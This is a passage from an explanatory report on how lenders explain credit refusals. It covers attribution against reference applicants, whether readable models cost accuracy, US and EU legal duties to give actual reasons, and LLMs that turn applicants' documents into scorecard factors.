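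The comparison also solves a problem that Zhang and colleagues point out. Adding 10 to every value of one curve and subtracting 10 from every value of another would leave every applicant's total unchanged, so the curves' raw values are partly arbitrary. The contributions stay the same because each shift appears in both the applicant's value and the reference average, and cancels out.

These amounts are exact in points or log-odds but not in percentages of risk. A contribution of 0.81 in log-odds multiplies the odds of default by 2.25, which raises a 10% risk to 20% and a 50% risk to about 69%. To say that a factor added ten percentage points to the applicant's risk, a letter would need a convention for the order in which to count the factors.

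A lender that explains refusals by comparing applicants with people who just passed still has to choose which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov tested the effect of this choice on simulated credit records, using a model made of many decision trees that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five runs, they compared 400 refused applicants with 50 randomly chosen people who had just passed, then with the 50 who were most similar to the refused applicant by the model's measure. The switch changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which they had written themselves, changed it for only about 7%.

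In the most extreme case, the applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The randomly picked group had the same average utilisation, so overdue payments explained the whole gap. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, but their average utilisation was 27%, so card borrowing became the main reason.

Comment 9(b)(2)-5 also accepts any method with results "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. Using similar applicants as the reference group probably wouldn't qualify if it changed the leading reason for a third of refusals. Whichever group it uses, the lender should fix it in advance and store it in the decision record. Otherwise the lender could choose whichever comparison gave the most convenient reason in each case.

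### What pairwise terms and correlated factors change

Suppose a scorecard also deducts 20 points from anyone who has both a missed payment and utilisation above 80%. An applicant has both, and the reference person has neither. If we add the missed payment to the reference person's record first, there is no extra deduction until we add the high utilisation, so the 20 points are attributed to utilisation. In the opposite order, they are attributed to the missed payment. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns 10 points to each factor, a split that is a convention but still adds up to the exact total.

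The split also depends on the reference person. If that person has a missed payment but low utilisation, all 20 points go to utilisation. A table of average points per factor is no longer enough, so the lender has to run the model on combinations of the applicant's and the reference person's records. With six groups of factors, this took Sudjianto and Burakov 64 model runs per reference person.

The resulting reasons can be odd. The same simulated applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, compared with an average of under seven years in the randomly picked group, yet the model counted this long history against the applicant. The researchers had deliberately built the simulation so that, at high utilisation, a younger credit file meant less risk. A letter that gave "length of credit history" as a reason would be faithful to this model, but almost any reader would take it to mean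 that the history was too short.

In Schwartz and colleagues' EBM for LendingClub loans, the pairwise term for income and loan amount made people with high incomes and small loans look riskier than people with low incomes and large loans. The separate curves for income and loan amount both ran in the expected direction. Because a pairwise term corrects the single curves, the total may still have been sensible, but the term would be a confusing reason by itself. Dropping such terms would have made little difference here, since adding up to nine of them improved the F1 score, which combines how many defaulters a model catches with how often its warnings are right, by at most 0.4%.

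Correlated factors cause a different problem, which affects purely additive models too. Suppose the age of an applicant's oldest account and the average age of all their accounts nearly always rise together. One model could assign most of the points to the first factor and another could assign them to the second, without noticeably changing anyone's total. A letter based on the first model would then cite "age of oldest account", and one based on the second would cite "average age of accounts". Each letter would be faithful to its own model, but the fitting process would have chosen between the two reasons arbitrarily.

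Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with made-up data in which three factors directly affected the outcome. Replacing one of them with a correlated factor raised the prediction error from 0.528 to 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. A lender therefore couldn't tell from accuracy alone which of the two models had the right factors.

One remedy is to treat closely related factors as a group. Sudjianto and Burakov combine balance, credit limit and utilisation because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. The group's contribution is more stable, but it doesn't show whether the letter should mention a high balance or a low limit.

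### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that unreadable models necessarily predict better, which is the usual argument for using them. On carefully prepared tabular data with meaningful columns, Rudin argues, complex models often do no better than simple ones, so high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read. Readability can also improve accuracy, because people can see what has gone wrong and correct it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to much larger gains.

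Rudin accepts that some field may need a black box but reports not having found such a field. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) claims more broadly that interpretable models "do not generally lead to a loss in accuracy". Whether this is true depends heavily on the choice of interpretable model.

Davis and colleagues compared several interpretable models on the records of 10,459 borrowers with home-equity credit lines, released by the credit-scoring company FICO. The models predicted which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments.

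| Model | Correct predictions | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 74.75% | 0.814 |
| Two-layer additive model | 74.12% | 0.810 |
| Random forest of 140 trees | 73.77% | 0.798 |
| Shallow optimal tree | 72.28% | 0.742 |
| One rule | 70.71% | 0.706 |

The two-layer additive model scores groups of related factors, which experts had to define, and then combines the group scores. It made about six more mistakes per thousand borrowers than the neural network, well within the margin of error. The shallow tree made about 25 more. Its ROC-AUC fell further behind, which matters to a lender because that measure doesn't depend on the pass mark. Davis and colleagues note that even a few percentage points are worth a lot of money in a market as large as US home lending.

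On the LendingClub data, Schwartz and colleagues trained their models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. The EBM had a ROC-AUC of 0.674, compared with 0.669 for XGBoost, a widely used model made of many trees, and 0.665 for logistic regression. They did not tune their models extensively, so XGBoost may have had more to gain from further tuning.

Plain linear models don't always come so close. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), a 2015 benchmark of 41 credit-scoring methods by Lessmann and colleagues found consistent gains of 0.03 to 0.05 in ROC-AUC for models that combine many others. In Datta and Prahallad's credit card data, the random forest beat logistic regression by 0.06. A lender that has compared a complex model only with logistic regression may therefore overestimate how much accuracy it would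 lose by using a readable model, because an EBM might recover much of the difference.

Comparisons outside credit mostly agree. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM had the best average ROC-AUC on 40 datasets, 0.919, with two leading tree-based models within 0.002. However, the EBM did especially well on the 16 synthetic datasets, and the published averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001 on the other 24. Two models in the same study that were more compact trailed the leaders by 0.006 to 0.014.

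The main evidence that interpretable models give up some accuracy comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that gives most of its methods extensive tuning. It ran 16 methods on 51 carefully chosen datasets and rated them with the Elo system from chess. The best neural network scored 1569, the EBM 1292 and linear models 919. These ratings imply that the network would beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets, and that the EBM would beat a linear model on about 90%. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14% less error than the EBM, 31% less than the linear model and 6% less than the top-rated network. The lead over the EBM and linear models may have grown since, because the benchmark now includes several newer models, listed in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026).

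*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) explains that additive models should struggle on data where the outcome depends on many factors in combination. The credit results suggest that default mostly does not depend on such combinations, at least with the columns in public datasets. A lender with richer data, such as the card transactions in Visa's study, could find a larger gap and would have to measure it on its own applicants.

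Rudin's claim holds well for additive models on ordinary credit data, where the loss of accuracy is often too small to detect. It holds less well for very short rules and shallow trees, and it's too strong as a general statement about tabular data.

The two credit datasets are also limited to people who received credit, so they can't be used to measure how accurate any of the models would be for people whom lenders refused, who are the ones who get the letters. Accepted applicants can differ greatly from applicants as a whole. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, an earlier approval policy accepted 69% of applicants, whose default rate was 3.3%, compared with 8.7% for all applicants.

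### Models with hundreds of terms

Additive models keep most of the accuracy partly because they can have many terms, but one objection is that people cannot really read a model with hundreds of curves. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, which lends the objection some support. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* also distinguishes an EBM, whose curves need a computer to evaluate, from a table of points that a person can add up.

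The objection is right that a model with 300 curves is hard to understand as a whole. Nobody can look at them all and foresee how the model will treat an unusual applicant, and a strange term can go unnoticed. But checking one applicant's letter is a much smaller task. Each curve gives one number for that applicant, and an auditor with a spreadsheet can add the numbers up, compare them with the reference and sort them by size. This takes hardly longer with 300 terms than with ten, and the result is still exact. An auditor can't get such a list from a large neural network, however much time they have.

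A model with many terms can still make a truthful letter uninformative. Suppose an applicant falls 100 points short of the reference across 200 terms, and the four largest shortfalls are 8, 7, 6 and 5 points. A letter that correctly lists these four accounts for only 26 of the 100 points. In the worked example above, length of history and card utilisation make up 55 of the 65 points that the applicant loses to people who just pass. A lender could store the share of the shortfall that the listed reasons cover in the decision record, and treat a low share as a sign that the model spreads its reasons over too many terms.

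More inputs also mean more chances for error. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 entries per person, so if staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. A list of three rules that used only age and past crimes predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did.

Lenders can often use fewer features in their models as well. Schwartz and colleagues ranked 87 features in the LendingClub data by importance and found that using more than the top ten brought no substantial improvement. Dropping features also removes many of the correlated ones that make reasons arbitrary.

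Counting terms is an imperfect measure of readability. Billa and colleagues, who count coefficients or tree nodes, acknowledge that this is only a proxy for how well people understand a model. For example, the model in Davis and colleagues' study has only one rule, which refuses anyone whose "external risk estimate" is below 72. But that estimate is itself a credit score, produced by another model that the rule doesn't show. An applicant who learned that their estimate was too low would still not know why. The same would be true of a factor that an LLM had produced from the applicant's documents.

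## The legal requirement that stated reasons be the actual reasons

A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the reasons it acted on. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, which requires a statement of reasons to give the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B implements the Act, and the CFPB's official commentary explains how the regulation applies to particular cases. Lenders call the refusal letter an *adverse action notice*, and they owe one for every refusal of a consumer's application, whether a person, a scorecard or an LLM made the decision.

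### What the letter has to contain

Under comment 9(b)(2)-2, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A letter can therefore break the rule by naming a factor the lender never used or by misdescribing one it did. For example, an applicant who owes $450 on a card with a $500 limit may lose points for high card utilisation. If an LLM words this as "too much debt", the letter would misdescribe the factor, because $450 is a small debt.

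Comment 9(b)(2)-4 adds that a lender using a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of a car. If a narrator replaced that factor with income because the car's age sounded odd, the letter would be more plausible but unlawful. There is no fixed number of reasons. The commentary advises that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, but this does not permit a lender to omit a fifth factor that mattered as much as the others.

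The law requires a stated reason to be true, but under comment 9(b)(2)-3 a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, and "too short a period of residence" is optional. This leaves the narrator less to get wrong. The small LLM in Pratama and Tseng's study got the direction of three factors wrong, and a bare list of factors can't contain that mistake. But a bare list can also mislead, because the law doesn't require the applicant to understand the reason. "Length of credit history" would be lawful even for Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicant, whose history was too long rather than too short.

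A lender can't cite an incomplete application as its reason for refusing credit if it had enough information to decide and did so. Nor can it say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. If the lender used a credit bureau's score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires it to disclose that score and the key factors that lowered it. Under comment 9(b)(2)-9, disclosing those factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal, because they explain the bureau's score rather than the lender's decision. An LLM given both the score factors and the lender's reasons could easily confuse them, since they often contain similar phrases.

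### Which component the applicant failed

Many lenders combine a scorecard with human review. For these lenders, comment 9(b)(2)-7 requires the reasons to come from the component the applicant failed. Comment 9(b)(2)-8 has a similar rule for automatic refusals.

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The scorecard refused the application | The factors scored |
| The application passed the scorecard and a reviewer refused it | The factors the reviewer considered, even if the scorecard also used them |
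| The score fell in a grey band and a reviewer refused the application | Both the scorecard and the review |
| A fixed rule, such as one about bankruptcy, refused the application | The specific factor in that rule |

These comments can be applied to a lender that has an LLM summarise every applicant's documents, though none of them mentions LLMs. The earlier applicant was refused because they scored 155 on the scorecard and the pass mark was 200, so the stated reasons have to be scored factors such as length of history and card utilisation. The LLM may have found gambling payments in the bank statements, and a loan officer might well have worried about them, but the letter can't give them as a reason because they played no part in the refusal.

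Now suppose another applicant passes the scorecard with 215, and the lender sends the file to a reviewer because the loan is large. The LLM's summary mentions frequent overdrafts and a job contract that ends in three months. The reviewer refuses the loan because of the contract. The letter has to cite employment. It can't cite the factors that lost the applicant a few points on the scorecard, or the overdrafts if the reviewer gave them no weight. Comment 9(b)(2)-6 ties the reasons for a human decision to the factors in the applicant's record that the decision-maker "actually reviewed". The summary can't show which of its points the reviewer relied on, so the reviewer has to record that when deciding.

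The summary may also be wrong. If the contract ran for three years, the reviewer would still have acted on "length of employment", and an applicant who saw only those words in the letter could not tell that there had been a mistake. Comment 9(b)(2)-3 permits a reason this brief. A lender that wanted applicants to catch such errors would also have to state the fact it relied on, such as the length of the contract.

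Suppose the lender refers scores in a grey band from 190 to 210 to a reviewer, and refuses an applicant with 195 points because the reviewer could not confirm their employer. The letter has to include reasons from the scorecard as well as the unconfirmed employer, and the commentary suggests keeping the total to four. It gives no method for dividing the four between the scorecard and the reviewer. The scorecard's shortfalls are measured in points but the reviewer's concern is not, so the lender needs its own rule and should store it in the decision record. A US lender using the Edinburgh layout would need letters of this kind for the "yellow" applications.

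The LLM in that layout can also act as a decision-maker, because it can send a case back for revision. If its flag turned an approval into a refusal, the applicant would have passed the scorecard but failed the compliance check. A letter attributing the refusal to the score would then be false, because the refusal was caused by an LLM that was supposed only to explain the decision.

Comment 9(b)(2)-7 is harder to apply if a reviewer approves whatever the LLM recommends. Regulation B classes every method as "judgmental" unless it is a scoring system that the lender has derived from data on past applicants and validated statistically. An LLM working from a prompt would probably count as judgmental, and the commentary assumes that a person makes judgmental decisions. The lender would still have to give accurate principal reasons, and if the reviewer added nothing, those reasons would be the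 factors that led to the LLM's recommendation. The tests of self-explanations suggest that the lender could not reliably identify those factors.

### What binds US lenders now

The CFPB used to have more specific guidance for lenders that used AI. Circular 2022-03 stated that the duty to give specific reasons applied to them in full, and that a model's complexity was no excuse. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) stated that these lenders could not rely on the checklist in the regulation's sample forms when the reasons listed there did not accurately or specifically identify the real ones. The law firm Cooley explained in *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023) that a reason such as "purchasing history" would be too vague under this circular. The lender would have to add details such as the type of business,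 its location or the goods the applicant had bought.

*CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024), by another law firm, Skadden, noted that this seemed to go beyond the sample forms. None of the reasons on those forms is as specific as a business's location, and one entry mentions only an unsatisfactory record of paying on time.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars had interpreted the law without changing it, so the Act, the regulation and the commentary still require accurate reasons. The commentary also carries more weight than the circulars did, because it is an official interpretation and the Act protects lenders from liability when they follow one in good faith. The notes to the sample forms still contain the rule about checklists, that a lender may not tick the closest reason when the actual one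 is missing.

The withdrawal makes it less certain how much detail a true reason needs. A lender whose model scores purchases at particular kinds of shop now has a better case for giving only "purchasing history" as the reason, which would be true but too vague for the applicant to dispute.

Regulation B's rules on notices have not changed since then, though other parts have. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because it harmed one group more than others. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center, a critic of the rule, lists the same three changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act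 Protections*. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* describes a separate rule on small business lending data, in force since 30 June.

But without the effects test, applicants can do less with a true reason. Suppose applicants learn from their letters that a lender scores the age of their cars, and this factor mostly hurts one ethnic group. Under the amended regulation, that effect is no longer enough for a claim of discrimination, so applicants would need evidence that the lender intended it or treated them differently.

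### When a score is itself the decision

Under European law, more depends on whether a machine made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, and a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A company that produces a score could try to avoid both rules by arguing that someone else makes the decision.

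SCHUFA is a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman identified as OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind its assessment. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling.

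The CJEU said that Article 22 applies if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

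The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't because it doesn't have the information. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that can explain the calculation. It also means such scoring is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

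According to a commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023), it was less clear whether the score could count as a decision, and the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use it. The outcome therefore depends on lenders' behaviour. The judgment gives no figure for how often a lender must follow a score to count as one that "draws strongly" on it.

The same reasoning could apply to an LLM that advises a reviewer. If reviewers follow 98 of its 100 recommendations to refuse, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision and require an explanation of the LLM's logic. The argument is weaker if the LLM only writes a summary and rates nobody, because the ruling concerned a score. Either way, a lender can measure its legal exposure by counting how often reviewers depart from the LLM's suggestions. Reviewers might agree with the LLM without relying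 on it, so the lender would also need some cases that they judged before seeing its output.

Under the US approach in Comment 9(b)(2)-7, the test is which step in the lender's own process the applicant failed. The CJEU instead looked for the output that settled the result in practice, even though another company formally made the decision afterwards. The two tests identify the same component when a scorecard has a strict pass mark, but they can identify different ones when a person signs off on a machine's output.

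### The procedure "actually applied"

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose from an explanation that didn't match the decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the company sent her a score and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain data about her. According to the Austrian court, this information showed that her credit standing was very good.

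The Austrian court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would receive the same value. Such a disclosure is very close to a scorecard with the applicant's own rows marked. To let CK check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

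The CJEU did not adopt the whole list, but it held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. But a company can't avoid the duty by saying that its system is complex. If the company in this case had sent CK a result that differed from its "actual" profiling, it would have to explain how it reached the actual result.

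A lender with a readable model has an advantage because the Court objected to complex formulas that an applicant could not follow, and a short points table can be both exact and easy to understand. A fluent paragraph from an LLM would meet the demand for plain language but would still fail if it described a different procedure from the one that produced the score.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. A scorecard makes this easy. On the scorecard described earlier, the applicant with 155 points got 30 of them for using more than half of their card limit. Using between 20% and 50% would have earned 60 points, raising the total to 185, which is still a refusal. Using less than 20% would have earned 90 points, for a total of 215 and an approval.

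This answer is useful, but it isn't a list of principal reasons. Compared with applicants who just passed, this applicant fell short most on length of history and second most on utilisation. Yet lower utilisation alone would have been enough for approval. A lender operating in both the US and the EU could truthfully name length of history first in its US letter and mention only utilisation in its EU letter. It would need to label the two kinds of answer clearly and, if an LLM wrote both letters, specify which kind each letter should give.

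Trade secrets can limit what the applicant sees, but not automatically. A company claiming a trade secret has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's in that case. The CJEU rejected an Austrian law that excluded such information as a general rule. So even when the applicant can't inspect the calculation, the authority or court can compare it with the explanation.

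### Two newer European rights

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, is aimed directly at lenders. National laws based on it must apply from 20 November 2026, so there has been almost no time to see how it works. Under Article 18, when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

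The word "involve" makes this right broader than the GDPR's. If a scorecard refers an application to a reviewer who decides independently, the decision isn't based solely on automated processing, so Article 22 may not apply. The directive still would, because the assessment used a scorecard. The right would therefore cover the grey-band cases that are hardest to explain, and the lender would have to describe what the scorecard contributed and what the reviewer did with it.

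Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives people another right to explanation. It covers decisions based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organisation using the system for an explanation. The organisation must then describe the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

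Article 86 is unusual in requiring an explanation of the system's role. If a lender's reviewer relied on an LLM's assessment of an applicant, the lender would have to explain what the LLM contributed, whereas a US letter can be complete without mentioning that an LLM was involved. But the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so many credit decisions may fall under the GDPR and the directive instead.

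Article 86 appears to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this general date covers all provisions that the EU did not postpone. An amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

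However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the first section of Chapter III. A lender could argue that no credit system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, which would leave Article 86 with nothing to apply to. The amending regulation also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An unchanged scorecard could therefore stay outside Article 86 indefinitely, but adding an LLM to it might be enough of a change to make the article apply. Systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits offices, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

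### Reasons supplied after the event

Under a related rule in US administrative law, courts judge an agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the order. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers convert shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The Commission relied on principles it found in earlier court decisions, but the Supreme Court concluded that those decisions didn't support the refusal. The Court would not consider the other grounds the Commission offered in court, because the Commission had not acted on them.

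The Commission then reconsidered the case and reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld the new decision in 1947. An agency can therefore keep its outcome, but it has to decide again on the new grounds rather than add them to the old decision.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a reason that the government had given when it announced its decision. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his department had prompted the Justice Department to request it. The Court accepted that the evidence could have supported adding the question, but it sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared to be contrived.

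This is the legal counterpart of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The stated reason made sense, and the decision might have been defensible, but the department had not made the decision for that reason. The Court discovered the mismatch only because it had unusually full records of how the department had reached its decision.

Under the *Chenery* rule, the problem with reasons written afterwards is that they may state grounds that were not part of the decision when the lender or agency made it. There is no harm in an LLM wording a refusal letter the next day if the grounds were part of the decision. A record stored at the time of the decision can show whether they were, provided that it includes the comparison group used to rank the reasons.

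Neither case binds private lenders. The rule applies more directly to a federal benefits agency that used a scorecard to reject a claim and an LLM to defend the rejection on appeal. If the LLM found a better argument in the claimant's file, the agency would have to decide the claim again before it could rely on that argument. State agencies must follow their own states' administrative law and constitutional due process requirements, so the details vary by state.

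### Detail, timing and remedy

The duties overlap on the need for actual reasons but give the person quite different things.

| Duty | Detail | When | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Specific principal reasons, with no need to explain how they counted | Within 30 days of a complete application | Damages and court orders |
| GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied, in plain terms | Normally within a month of a request | Human intervention, a chance to contest the decision, and compensation for harm |
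| Consumer Credit Directive | The assessment, its automated logic and its effect on the decision | On request | A review by the lender |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no set deadline | An explanation |
| *Chenery* rule | The grounds on which the agency acted | When the agency decides | A new decision by the agency |

A US lender can send the reasons with the refusal or notify the applicant of the right to ask for them. For business credit, the timing can be more flexible. The duty can arise earlier than a lender expects. If someone asks what mortgage they might get, and the lender evaluates their information and replies that it wouldn't approve one because of a past bankruptcy, the CFPB's commentary treats that reply as denying an application. A lender whose chat assistant gave such an answer could owe a formal notice without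 any loan officer knowing.

None of these remedies guarantees the loan. If a scorecard correctly refused an application but the letter gave a false reason, the corrected letter would still be a refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an individual can recover actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and legal costs. An applicant who spent months fixing the wrong problem could have real losses, but they may be hard to prove. The European right to a review is more useful when the letter shows that an input was wrong, because a person at the lender can correct it and decide again.

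Under Regulation B, an inadvertent error in a notice, such as one caused by a computer malfunction, is not a violation if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid it. The lender must correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it. It is an open question whether a false reason written by an LLM would qualify, because such errors are unintentional but also a well-known weakness of the technology. A lender that never compared its letters with the decision record would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable.

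## Language models that prepare the inputs and help build the model

When an LLM reads an applicant's documents and supplies the values that the scorecard adds up, it may get a fact wrong. The refusal letter can then match the scorecard exactly and still be based on that mistake.

Suppose in December 2026 an applicant sends a lender a letter from her employer. According to the letter, she joined on a fixed-term contract until 28 February 2027, which the employer has since extended to 28 February 2029. The lender's software gives the text to an LLM with a fixed list of questions, such as whether the job is permanent, fixed-term or casual, and when the contract ends. Ordinary code converts the end date into months remaining. The scorecard awards 10 points for less than six months, 25 for six to 24 months and 45 for anything longer. Her other factors total 170 points, and the pass mark is 200.

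With the correct date, she has about 26 months left, earns 45 points and passes with 215. If the LLM picks the original end date instead, she appears to have less than three months left, earns 10 points and fails with 180. The letter will then name the remaining length of her contract as a principal reason. That reason will be true to the scorecard, and anyone who redoes the sum will also get 180.

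### Turning text into factors

A lender could replace questions with an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* gives the example of a lender that turns each applicant's stated reason for borrowing into 384 or 768 numbers and feeds them to a tree model. Unlike the factors produced by questions with a fixed set of answers, these numbers have no names, so the lender would struggle to put one in a refusal letter.

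McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) tried this on hospital records in *CHiLL*. A radiologist wrote 105 yes-or-no questions about chest X-ray reports, such as whether the patient has an enlarged heart. The open LLM Flan-T5 answered them, and a linear model weighed the answers. In separate tests, the LLM inferred ten common diagnoses from hospital notes. Its answers predicted readmission and death about as well as the diagnosis codes hospitals had recorded. A model using 30,000 word features predicted better, but it had too many weights for a person to take in.

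In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023), the LLM also invents the questions. The system finds texts that its current factors can't tell apart. For example, two restaurant reviews may both praise the food and the atmosphere, but one gives three stars and the other five. The LLM might then propose "menu variety" as a new factor, with a question, a closed list of answers and a guide to choosing between them. The system keeps the factor only if it improves predictions. For each new text, GPT-4 answers every question and quotes a supporting passage, code converts the answers to +1, 0 or −1, and a linear model adds them up.

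On three sets of short reviews and poems, this method got 89.6% of cases right on average, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 that gave no readable reasons. On fake news it got only 75.5%, compared with 95.0%. GPT-4's answers may have been part of the problem. For the median factor, they agreed with human annotators' answers 89% of the time on restaurant reviews but only 55% on fake news. One fake-news factor was about fact-checking, and GPT-4 assessed it without access to any outside source.

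*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) predicted people's brain activity as they listened to stories. For one listener, the answers to 29 yes-or-no questions about the words predicted it slightly better than an established set of 985 features.

Later designs reduce the need to query an LLM for every text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) trains a layer of a language model so that individual neurons stand for named concepts, and a linear step turns their values into a prediction. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues use a small language model to label the concepts as well. A lender could run such a model on its own machines but would still have to check that each neuron responds to what its label describes.

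*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, from October 2026, contains the most relevant credit test. It used 500 records from the FICO home-equity data, written out as text. Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied ten yes-or-no features, and their values, for a logistic regression. In each of up to 15 rounds, the software gave the LLM feedback on which features had helped and which borrowers the regression had misclassified, and the LLM replaced the weak features. The regression classified 65.3% of borrowers correctly with the first set of features and 69.0% with the final set.

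The same LLM scored 50.7% when it classified the borrowers directly, labelling about four fifths of them as risky although only half were. The features therefore greatly improved on the LLM's direct classifications, but those were a weak baseline. In the larger study by Davis and colleagues, a single cutoff on an existing credit score was right 70.7% of the time on data from the same source.

All ten final features were thresholds on existing columns, such as whether a borrower's revolving debt exceeded 40% of the limit. Ordinary code can check these without error, so this test provides little evidence of how well an LLM reads documents.

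One of the features has a misleading name, even though its number is right. It indicates whether the "last illegal trade" was within the past 12 months, which the LLM described as "recent illegal-trade activity". In credit reporting, a trade is an account, and the original FICO column records the months since the borrower's last delinquency, or late payment. The column had apparently been renamed in this study's copy of the data. The regression works equally well under either name, but a lender that used the LLM's wording in a refusal letter would be accusing the applicant of breaking the law.

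### When the judgement moves to the LLM

How much of the decision the LLM makes depends on what the questions ask.

| Task | Example | How someone can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a fact | When does the contract end? | Find the date in the document |
| Classify | Is the job permanent, fixed-term or casual? | Compare the document with written definitions |
| Rate | How stable is the applicant's employment? | Form a separate opinion |
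| Predict | Is the applicant likely to repay? | Wait to see what happens |

Suppose the lender replaces the question about the contract's end date with an LLM's rating of "employment stability", worth 10 points for low, 25 for medium and 45 for high. The lender can truthfully cite employment stability in a refusal letter, and the scorecard shows exactly how many points the applicant lost for it. But the applicant can't tell whether the LLM lowered the rating because of the end date, a recent change of employer or the kind of work. The LLM's judgement is now below what Jansen and Pehlke call the explainability barrier.

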